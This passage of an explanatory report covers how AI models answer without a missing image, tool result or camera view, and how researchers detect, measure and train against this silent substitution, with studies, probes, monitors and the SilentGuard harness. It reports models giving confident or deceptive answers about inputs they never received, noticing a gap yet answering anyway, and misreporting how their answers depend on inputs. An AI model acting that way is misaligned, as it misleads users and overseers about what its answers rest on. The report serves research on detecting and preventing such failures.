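The loss argument applies even more strongly to driving policies trained to copy a human than to image questions. Here *A* is the driver's next action, *V* the camera image and *Q* the previous action. In Wen and colleagues' red-light example, where the action changes once in 600 time steps, a policy that ignores the camera image incurs an average penalty of only 0.012 per step, even if the image fully determines every action. That is less than a twentieth of the 0.325 penalty in the mole example.

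The second argument needs changing for driving, because recordings of ordinary driving do include glare and fog. But the person driving may have seen the road better than the camera did. The training example then pairs a washed-out image with normal driving, and a policy trained on it would learn to carry on. A recording of steering and pedals also contains no warning to a supervising driver, so a policy can't learn to give one by copying it.

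This is an inference about training by imitation, and it may not apply to Tesla's cars. The public record of the federal investigations doesn't show how Tesla trained the system that drove in the nine crashes. Tesla's degradation detection system could also have failed because of a badly chosen threshold or ordinary program code, and these arguments cover neither.

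## Does the model notice that its input is missing?

Models often show no sign of noticing a gap in their input, and when they do identify one, they sometimes answer anyway. Given problems that lacked necessary information, two reasoning models in one study identified the gap in about half and declined to answer only about a fifth. Researchers can often tell from a vision-language model's internal activity that an image is blank or wrong, but that doesn't prove the model uses this information when deciding whether to answer.

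If a model doesn't detect that an image upload failed, the model or the software around it needs better detection. If the model does detect the failure but describes a mole anyway, it needs to be allowed to report the failure or given an incentive to do so.

### Identifying the gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. In a typical problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left, but the total number of slices in the pizza is missing.

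A judge model checked whether each model had identified the missing input in its written reasoning. The last column of the table shows how often a model declined to answer after identifying it.

| Model | Condition | Identified the gap | Declined | Declined after identifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| | Prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
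| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| | Prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

(For Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, the paper also gives a detection rate of 77.8%, which would lower the last figure to about 82%.)

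The unchanged DeepSeek model identified the gap but still answered in about 27% of problems, and it gave no sign of noticing the gap in about 55%. The figures for Qwen were 32% and 47%. Declining every time they identified a gap would have prevented only a third to two-fifths of the models' unsupported answers.

The prompt told the models to check that they had all the information they needed and to state what was missing. DeepSeek then declined to answer almost three times as often, but the share of gaps it identified rose by only 11 percentage points. Both models still answered about 99% of complete problems, so the prompt made them decline mostly when information was missing.

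The plain reinforcement learning rewarded declining on incomplete problems and penalised it on complete ones. Judge-Then-Solve also required the model to write a verdict, answerable or unanswerable, before it began solving the problem. This nearly eliminated the difference between how often the models identified a gap and how often they declined, but Qwen still missed about 27% of the gaps. It also led to some complete problems being declined. DeepSeek answered only 92.4% of them, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, while Qwen's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

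These detection rates count only the gaps mentioned in the models' output, and prompting the models to check for gaps will probably produce more mentions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested what models recognise before they finish by interrupting five reasoning models partway through flawed mathematics problems and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had originally gone in circles until they reached the length limit, the interrupted model could correctly answer "I don't know".

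The researchers also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable, and the models' explanations were often correct. But asking this reveals that the problem has a flaw. A correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when told there is one, which is weaker evidence that it had already found the flaw.

The original prompt explicitly offered "I don't know" as an answer, yet the weakest of these models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, declined only 16.9% of the flawed problems in the main test. When Liu and colleagues monitored its reasoning and intervened to encourage abstention, the rate rose to 60.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

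Similarly, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that models that reason about images reflected more on the image and on their own reasoning when critical visual information was missing, but had limited ability to decline to answer.

### Reading the loss from internal activity

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the image is blank. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain information about whether the image is blank in an easily readable form.

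Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from just before it began to answer. The probes distinguished blank or wrong images from valid ones with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet when the image was blank, the model still answered 72% of questions as if the image were valid.

The probes could have succeeded even if the model never noticed the problem, which is the simpler explanation. A model that can describe a black rectangle must represent its blackness somehow, and a probe can learn to read that. SigLIP, a separate program that measures how well an image matches a text, had no access to the model's activations but did better than the probes, with an AUC of 0.92. The probes therefore show that the information was available to the model, but not that the model recognised that it lacked a usable image.

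*Mirage Probes* instead tests whether a model's activity when the image is present reveals that it is answering much as it would without the image. The researchers ran each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the response given without the image expressed uncertainty or said the question was impossible to answer. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

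A probe might learn to recognise topics instead of mirages, so the researchers also reworded each question four times. They used the rewordings to build training pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. The table shows how often classifiers trained on these pairs predicted the correct label on three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the classifier used | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
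|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Words of the response | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| | Activations with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| | Difference in activations with and without the image | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Words of the response | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| | Activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| | Difference in activations with and without the image | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

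The probes that used only activations with the image beat the word-based classifier by 1 to 13 points. This suggests the activations contain some information that the wording of the response doesn't, though not much on some benchmarks.

The difference probes did much better, but they could probably recover part of the label from how similar the two responses were. The label depends largely on whether the responses match, and the probes used activations recorded while the model processed those same responses. Nearly identical responses would probably produce similar activations.

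The labels are also indirect. A model might read a scan correctly and answer "no", then guess "no" without the scan, and its first response would still be labelled mirage-like. The study is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Neither kind of probe tests whether a model notices a missing image, because the first uses only runs that include the image and the second needs the researcher to supply runs with and without it.

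### Text habits or a false internal picture

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. The model either answers from patterns in the text and ignores visual information, or forms a false internal picture and answers from that. A model without the mole photograph might write "melanoma" because that word often follows such questions, or because its activations resemble those that a photograph of a melanoma would produce. If so, removing giveaway patterns from the questions should reduce the first kind of mirage but not the second. Asadi and colleagues had suggested a similar division after GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess without the image.

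The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the benchmark of questions about medical scans. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as needing the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. For Ovis, the question's text raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD. The researchers infer from these differences that VQA-RAD mirages mostly come from false internal pictures, because the text helps the model so little.

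However, a text habit can produce an answer without being helpful. A model that answers "no" to most questions about scans needs no picture, and its responses would count as mirage-like whether or not they were correct. The researchers also trained separate probes on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that needed an image. If those questions mostly produced false pictures, this should have made the signal clearer, but accuracy didn't improve. The researchers describe the split as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require intervening on the model's activations.

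### What models say about a missing input

Another approach is to ask the model whether its input is sufficient. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model received a film's plot summary without its poster and listed the film's genres. It also predicted which genres it would list with the poster and stated whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

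The table gives medians across models and missing inputs. The last column is the share of changed answers for which the model had flagged its input as insufficient.

| Task | The two inputs | Predicted change | Actual change | Changes flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table, drawing | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
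| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| Whether a function is odd, even or neither | Formula, graph | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. For the network and function tasks, predicting no change was reasonable because both inputs contain the same information, but most of the models read the text version more accurately.

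The film figures exaggerate the effect of the poster because one added or dropped genre counted as a change, and the open-weight models often gave unstable lists. Just switching to the prompt that asked for a self-report changed the list for a median of 60% of inputs. But when the researchers used the same plain prompt before and after restoring the missing input, 60.6% of these models' answers still changed, compared with a predicted 8.8%.

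The predictions were also lower because the prompt included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, the median prediction of two models rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still less than half their actual rate of 68.8%.

On the film task, restoring the other input changed the answer in 77.6% of cases where models flagged their input as insufficient, compared with 70.1% across all inputs, so the flag added little information. On the driving questions, the corresponding figures were 100% and 28.7%. This suggests that models can sometimes detect when they lack important evidence, although that test had only 55 questions.

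Models were also inaccurate about which input their answer depended on when they had both. On the film task, their statements implied in 14.3% of cases that neither input alone would have produced the answer, but this was true in 38.0%. On the driving questions, however, when a statement pointed to a single set of camera views, it was the set containing the relevant evidence 97.3% of the time. A model can therefore correctly identify where the evidence is but still misreport how its own answer depends on it.

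The self-report prompts named the missing input, so the models did not have to detect the loss. Their errors suggest that, besides failing to detect a loss or failing to report it, a model may underestimate how much the missing input matters. Reasoning before answering can help. Given only the poster, Gemma 4 E2B called its input insufficient 5.9% of the time without reasoning and 56.7% of the time with it. About 95% of the claims made with reasoning preceded a changed answer.

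### Unaware, or aware and silent?

Models sometimes notice that input is missing but don't say so in their answer. Gu and colleagues' models often wrote that a condition was missing before they answered, and some agents report a figure even after an explicit warning about it. The evidence is less clear for missing images, because much of it comes from probes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information a system represents from the information it uses. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. Probes could decode the count from final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. Some middle-layer activations did affect the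 answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

Giving a model permission to decline, on both intact and missing inputs, could separate the two readings. If the model already detects that its input is missing, permission should make it decline mainly in those cases. Gu and colleagues' prompt had this effect on text problems. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction to abstain cut the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 7.0%, but raised false abstention on valid images from 1.6% to 38.0%. Asking the model first whether the image supported the question cut mirages to 0.8% and raised false abstention to 71.4%. Permission seems to have made this model decline more often in general, rather than revealing an accurate judgement that it had already made but not expressed. This model is smaller and older than the Qwen model in the text experiment, so the difference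 between the two results may not be due to the missing images.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identified a pattern of activations associated with questions that a given passage can't answer. Strengthening this pattern made models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Weakening it reduced the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The pattern affects whether models decline, but it may reflect a general tendency to decline more than it reflects recognition that information is missing.

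If removing such a pattern has no effect, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns against treating the removal of a single direction as a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information is still readable.

A stricter test would combine a prompt that permits the model to decline with a transfer of internal activity. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaces a model's internal states for one image with those for another and checks whether its answer moves towards the second image's answer. Researchers could similarly take the activity from a run with a missing photograph and transfer only the part that a probe classifies as "no image" into a run with a valid photograph. If the model then declined under the prompt that permits it, the signal would affect its decision. If it still answered under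 the ordinary prompt after the same transfer, that would be good evidence that the model can use the signal but needs permission to act on it.

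## How can the substitution be detected?

Developers can test for silent substitution before release by removing or replacing the primary signal and checking whether the answers change. After release, checking the input or the tool's result works much better than monitoring the system's confidence, though these checks mostly catch faults their designers anticipated. In the best test of such a check on agents, warning the model about a bad result did little to reduce wrong answers, while withholding the result almost eliminated them.

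### A removal test, step by step

For the system that reads photographs of moles, a removal test could have four steps:

1. Run each case intact, at least twice. Models often vary their answers, and the difference between two intact runs shows how much change to expect by chance.
2. Blank the photograph or leave it out, and keep everything else the same. The prompt shouldn't mention the change, because telling GPT-5.1 that its image was missing lowered its accuracy.
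3. Replace the photograph with one of another mole that calls for a different answer.
4. Compare the answers and the stated confidence case by case, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

| Blank photograph | Wrong photograph | What this suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | The system ignored the photograph | Whether it also does so when the message gives no hint |
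| Confident answer | Answer follows the wrong photograph | It uses a photograph when it has one and substitutes silently when it has none | Which cue it falls back on |
| Declines | Answer follows the wrong photograph | It detects a missing photograph | Whether it could ever spot another patient's photograph |
| Declines | Declines | It detects both faults, or declines too readily | Whether it would detect a subtler fault, such as blur |

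A system that declines too readily will also decline some of the intact cases, so the intact runs resolve the ambiguity in the last row. If the answer stays the same but confidence drops, the photograph probably had some influence.

If a model gives the same answer without the image in a single case, that proves little, because the cue and the image usually point to the same answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore suggest comparing all of a model's responses to a type of question with and without the image. The test also needs questions whose correct answer depends on the image, because images added very little accuracy in some of the subjects that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

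Car testers use a physical version of the second step. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, specifies how laboratories should cover a car's radar or camera (Euro NCAP, 2025). According to an earlier version of the procedure (Euro NCAP, 2023), a car should not keep operating with reduced competency when a sensor is blocked, and the driver should know the reason. But a covered lens is an obvious fault, so a car could pass this test and still fail to warn the driver in glare or thin fog.

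### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Removal tests also reveal which benchmark questions a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method removes those questions, so that the remaining ones are a better test of vision:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The tester removes each question that at least one model got right.
3. As an optional step, the tester trains a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and removes any further questions it can answer.
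4. The models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without its optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. The cleaning removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table gives the models' accuracy with images, before and after the benchmarks were cleaned.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
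| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The new order could easily be due to chance, because it depends on about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. But GPT-5.1 also lost an eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to explain by chance.

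The main objection, which Asadi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the cleaned set depends on which models are compared. Suppose every question in a benchmark needs its image and has five options. If three models guess independently, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean will remove all of those. With ten models, it would remove 89%. B-Clean actually removed about 75%, so the models probably got help from the text, but lucky guesses may explain many of the removals.

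Cleaning also puts the models in the comparison at a disadvantage. A model that ignored every image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because B-Clean had removed every question it got right. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing. A model outside the comparison could score higher just by guessing differently, so Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing outside models' scores with these.

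*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a milder rule, which removes a question only if a panel of models scores an average of at least two thirds on it without the image. If three models guessed among five options, this rule would remove only about 10% of questions by chance. But it keeps questions that only one model has memorised. Together with a filter that removes questions every model gets right, the rule removed 30% of 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks.

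### Monitoring the health of the input

A removal test measures how a system behaves without an input, but detecting whether an input is missing during use requires a monitor that checks every input while the system runs. For a file, ordinary code can check that it exists and isn't empty. A camera is harder to check because it keeps sending images even when dirt or fog hides part of the view. In *VALISENS* (2025), an object detector's accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition got worse.

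*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) describes a monitor for driver-assistance cameras. For each image, a small network estimates the severity *s*, from 0 to 1, of 12 problems, including fog, glare and a blocked lens. The monitor then computes a health index by multiplying together a term (1 − *s*)<sup>*w*</sup> for each problem, where *w* is larger for more dangerous problems. Glare has a *w* of 1.65, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the index from 1 to 0.7<sup>1.65</sup> = 0.56. Aher classes anything below 0.6 as critical. Because the terms are multiplied, one severe problem can lower the index even if the image is otherwise clear.

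Aher added each problem to ordinary driving images at increasing severity and ran a standard object detector on them. Seven of the 12 problems eventually cut the detector's accuracy by at least 20%. The monitor was set to warn when the index fell below 0.8. In all seven cases it warned before accuracy had dropped that far, on average 0.47 earlier on the severity scale. The margin was 0.50 for fog but only 0.10 for motion blur.

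The monitor also warned about the other five problems, including glare, although none of them reduced the detector's accuracy by as much as 20%. Some of its lead times may therefore be long because it warns readily about everything. The severity scale doesn't convert into seconds, so the experiment can't show whether a driver would have had time to react. On real photographs of bad weather, the monitor identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, but those photographs had no severity measurements to check the index against.

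Real examples with reliable labels are hard to get. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), a paper on dirty camera lenses, points out that different people may grade the same blockage differently. The position of the dirt also matters, since a smear over the sky is less dangerous than one over the road ahead.

Monitors may miss faults they were not designed to detect. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that is designed to detect two faults, a covered lens and an abrupt change in brightness. On one public dataset, it caught 66.7% of the faults within its declared scope and 1.6% of the faults outside it. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, which is encouraging, but the video was too short to rule out a false alarm every three or four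 hours.

A fault can also be too small to trigger an alarm. In driving tests for DEKRA's *Correctly adjusted sensors essential for safety* (2023), sensors were misaligned too slightly for the car's self-diagnosis to report a fault, but even the smallest of these misalignments could cause a dangerous malfunction. Tesla also has to choose how much degradation should trigger its detector.

### Why confidence is a weak alarm

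A system's confidence in its output is readily available but may not give early warning of failure. In Aher's comparison, the object detector's average confidence closely followed its accuracy (correlation 0.90) but gave no warning before the detector failed. One likely reason is that the average includes only objects the detector has found. A pedestrian it misses in fog has no confidence score and so doesn't lower the average.

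Confidence is a poor guide for vision-language models too. *Detect Before You Leap* tested several ways of telling valid images from blank or wrong ones. One method collected 11 answers to the same question and measured how much their meaning varied. Its AUC was 0.606, not much better than guessing. Rewording the question and checking whether the answer changed did even worse, at 0.550. A model can give the same answer every time, such as that a mole is harmless, even without a photograph.

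### Matching the image to the question

*Detect Before You Leap* proposes checking whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. The check uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, and has three parts:

1. Simple pixel statistics identify blank images and noise. If no image arrives, the system substitutes a black one, which this part then rejects.
2. For other images, CLIP divides the picture into patches and compares each patch with the question at each of its 32 layers. The method averages the ten best matches at each layer.
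3. A score combines the overall match between image and question (50%), the patch matches in the later layers (25%), their rise from the earlier layers (15%) and the trend across all layers (10%). If the score is too low, the system declines to answer.

In one analysis, the patch matches started at about 0.11 to 0.12 whether or not the image fitted the question. In the later layers, they rose to about 0.20 for images that fitted but stayed at 0.12 to 0.14 for those that didn't.

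The main test had 19,004 cases. A quarter had the right image, a quarter a wrong image of the same kind, a quarter an unrelated image and a quarter a black one. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, answered without any check. Between 57.3% and 75.0% of all cases ended in a mirage, meaning that the model answered despite an invalid image and didn't admit a problem. Only 75% of the cases had invalid images, so the models did this in at least three quarters of them. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the models to answer directly and said no explanation was needed.

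The check reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, letting through a tenth of the invalid cases. It correctly sorted 83.5% of all cases into valid, unrelated and blank. The remaining errors, about 9% of all cases, must be almost entirely valid images that the check rejected. Only a quarter of the cases had valid images, so the check rejected roughly a third of the valid images. The best combined version, which also used the vision-language model to classify the image, had a mirage rate of 6.4% and rejected about a fifth of valid images.

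This many false abstentions would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most images are valid. If 200 of 10,000 mole photographs failed to upload, the full check would reject more than 3,000 good photographs. Checking the pixel statistics alone would catch the failed uploads and reject only about 90 good photographs. In the test, this simpler check caught every blank image and wrongly flagged about 1% of valid ones.

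The full check is therefore mainly useful against wrong images, but it does worst on some of the most dangerous ones. On chest X-rays in the ReXVQA benchmark, its score was no better than chance at separating the right X-ray from another patient's (AUC 0.497). This is unsurprising, because a question about the lungs fits almost any chest X-ray. Comparing the patient number on the scan with the one on the request would catch a misrouted X-ray more reliably.

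The layer-by-layer comparison may also be unnecessary. SigLIP reached an AUC of 0.908 using only a single overall match and the same blank-image check, against 0.880 for the layer-by-layer comparison. A probe on one model's internal activations reached 0.903 without that check, but outsiders can't probe a closed model.

Another option is to run the removal test on live requests. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a supervising program could compare each response with the one the model gives without the image, and treat a close match as a warning. They report that a companion study on heart imaging used such comparisons to reduce a system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs take time and cost money, and a correct answer may raise a false alarm if the model could also have guessed it without the image.

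### SilentGuard's count check

The status declarations and answer checks described earlier help when a tool result looks unusable or the agent's answer doesn't match it, but they don't help much when a service returns a believable number for the wrong question. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a harness that tests such numbers by sending the service extra queries.

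Suppose a catalogue contains 150 tumour samples, and a user asks how many of them passed quality control. The right answer is 90. The agent's request has a slightly wrong name for the quality filter, so the service ignores it and returns 150 with a success status. SilentGuard then asks for the tumour samples that did not pass, and for all tumour samples:

| Query | Filter works | Service ignores the quality filter |
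|---|---|---|
| Tumour samples that passed | 90 | 150 |
| Tumour samples that did not pass | 60 | 150 |
| Sum of the two | 150 | 300 |
| All tumour samples | 150 | 150 |

The number of samples that passed and the number that did not must add up to the total, 150. With the faulty filter they add up to 300, so the service cannot have applied the request correctly. SilentGuard repeats this check for every condition in the request.

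If a count fails a check, the harness runs the query again. After a second failure, it removes the count from the result and sends the agent a message that the count could not be verified. It then rejects any final answer whose count has not passed a check. After two rejections, it returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

Real services often have faults like the one in the example. The researchers sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 mishandled at least one without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Three services ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 tested for page limits silently returned fewer records than requested.

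### What happened when the harness withheld the value

In the main experiment, seven open-weight models attempted 36 counting tasks on a simulated catalogue, with six kinds of silent fault. The first three columns of figures are shares of runs with a fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
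| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and permitted it to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had little effect, although the models' output often reflected it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Those answers gave the user a sign of trouble, so the 70.1% overstates how often the substitution was silent.

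Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no model exceeded 4%. Permission also had no effect without evidence of a fault. When the prompt allowed the model to abstain but only warned that services can be unreliable, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

In a test with a second model as judge, the error rate was much lower only when the judge both saw the extra queries and could block the value. When it saw only the request and the result, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether it could block the value or only advise the agent. When it also saw the extra queries, 71.2% were wrong if it could only advise and 6.1% if it could block.

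Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without protection and 0.5% with SilentGuard. Sol had the highest error rate without protection, 89.4%, but a warning alone reduced it to 11.3%. Telling the three models to run the check themselves also prevented most wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

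### Faults that SilentGuard cannot fix or see

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers by abstaining, but it rarely recovers the right ones. Correct answers under a fault fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the original 16.4% came from a fault that usually left the requested count intact but broke SilentGuard's extra queries, so SilentGuard withheld correct counts. If a quarter of all runs had a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% for an unprotected agent.

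The researchers also tried a version that repaired failed counts by calculating them another way. It gave the right count in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was designed for. On six new kinds of fault, however, it made 49 wrong repairs and marked them as verified.

Agents recovered much more often when the harness reported what was wrong with their request. In tests on nine real services, where the agents' documentation had one filter name slightly wrong, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The count check contributed little, and nearly all the gain came from comparing each request with the service's published list of parameters, which turned a silent failure into an explicit error that the agent could correct.

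The count check misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. If a service treats "tumour" as "starts with tumour", it may include samples labelled "tumour-adjacent", but the matching and non-matching samples will still add up to the total. Faults of this kind explain why 24.5% of answers were still wrong on the six new faults, compared with 61.1% without protection. When the check detected one of the new faults, SilentGuard never released a wrong count.

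An out-of-date table would presumably pass too, since its records still add up. The check also can't detect a condition that the agent left out, and it may raise a false alarm if some records have no value for the filter or the total changes between queries. A single looked-up value, such as a bank balance, can't be split into two parts that add up, so the harness would need another source to compare it with.

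## Can a model be trained to report the missing input?

Training can make a model report a missing input far more often, but mostly for the kinds of missing input it was trained on. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for saying when it could not complete a task, and GPT-5 gave far fewer deceptive answers about missing images than its predecessor, though a later version did worse. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was blank, which almost eliminated mirages on blank images, but the models also declined to answer questions about some valid images. Other research trains models to answer as well as possible without the input, which can make silent substitution more accurate and harder to notice.

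### Rewarding an honest admission

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version on tasks it could not complete. Some were coding tasks made impossible by an obstacle such as missing network access. Others needed a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. OpenAI also removed important content from users' requests, such as the image from a question about an image. In each case, OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

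Ordinary scoring can reward a model for a likely guess about a photograph it never received. A developer who has removed the photograph can instead score the model on whether it reports that the photograph is missing, and give no credit for a guess, even a correct one.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, its previous leading reasoning model. For the missing-image test, it removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The table shows the share of replies that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

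| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

The two models differ in many other ways, so the special training may not explain the whole improvement. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This much smaller gain suggests that GPT-5 learned more about missing images and broken tools than about unanswerable questions in general.

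The tool failures in the training tasks were also relatively easy to recognise, because a disabled tool or an error code is an explicit sign of failure. Agents in other studies had the most trouble when a tool returned partial data or an unusable result marked "ok". GPT-5's low rate with broken tools is therefore little evidence of how it would handle these less obvious failures.

### When the output format leaves no room to decline

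Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. On closer inspection, OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". It then reported the strict and lenient prompts separately. These are the failure rates for the reasoning versions of the two models:

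| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Suppose a program sends a model a chart, asks how many bars are taller than 50, and tells it to output only an integer. If the chart doesn't arrive, the model can't reply "The chart is missing" without breaking that rule, but it can reply "7". OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized the format instruction.

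In this example, it would be more useful for the model to break the rule and reply with a sentence saying that the chart is missing. The program would probably fail to read the sentence as an integer, and the error would alert someone to the problem, whereas it would store "7" with the rest of its data. But developers also depend on models to follow formats, and a model that broke them whenever it was unsure would cause many other errors. The conflict disappears if the prompt allows a reply such as "NONE" when there is no chart. In the experiments on school mathematics and tool failures, prompts that let a model declare a problem unsolvable or a retrieval FAILED avoided the conflict in the same way.

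The format doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate under both kinds of rule, and GPT-5.2 was about 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even under the lenient rules. Something else in GPT-5.2's training must have made it more likely to answer without the chart, and OpenAI has not identified it.

The 9% figure for GPT-5 is not directly comparable with the 34% for GPT-5.1 or the higher figure for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI changed what it counted. In the first report it counted replies that it classified as deceptive, and in the second it counted any attempt at an answer. A guess with a clear warning could therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is sounder because both models took the same test.

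GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of ordinary traffic, far less than GPT-5.1, but it was much worse when an image was missing. Missing images are presumably too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the overall rate much.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2

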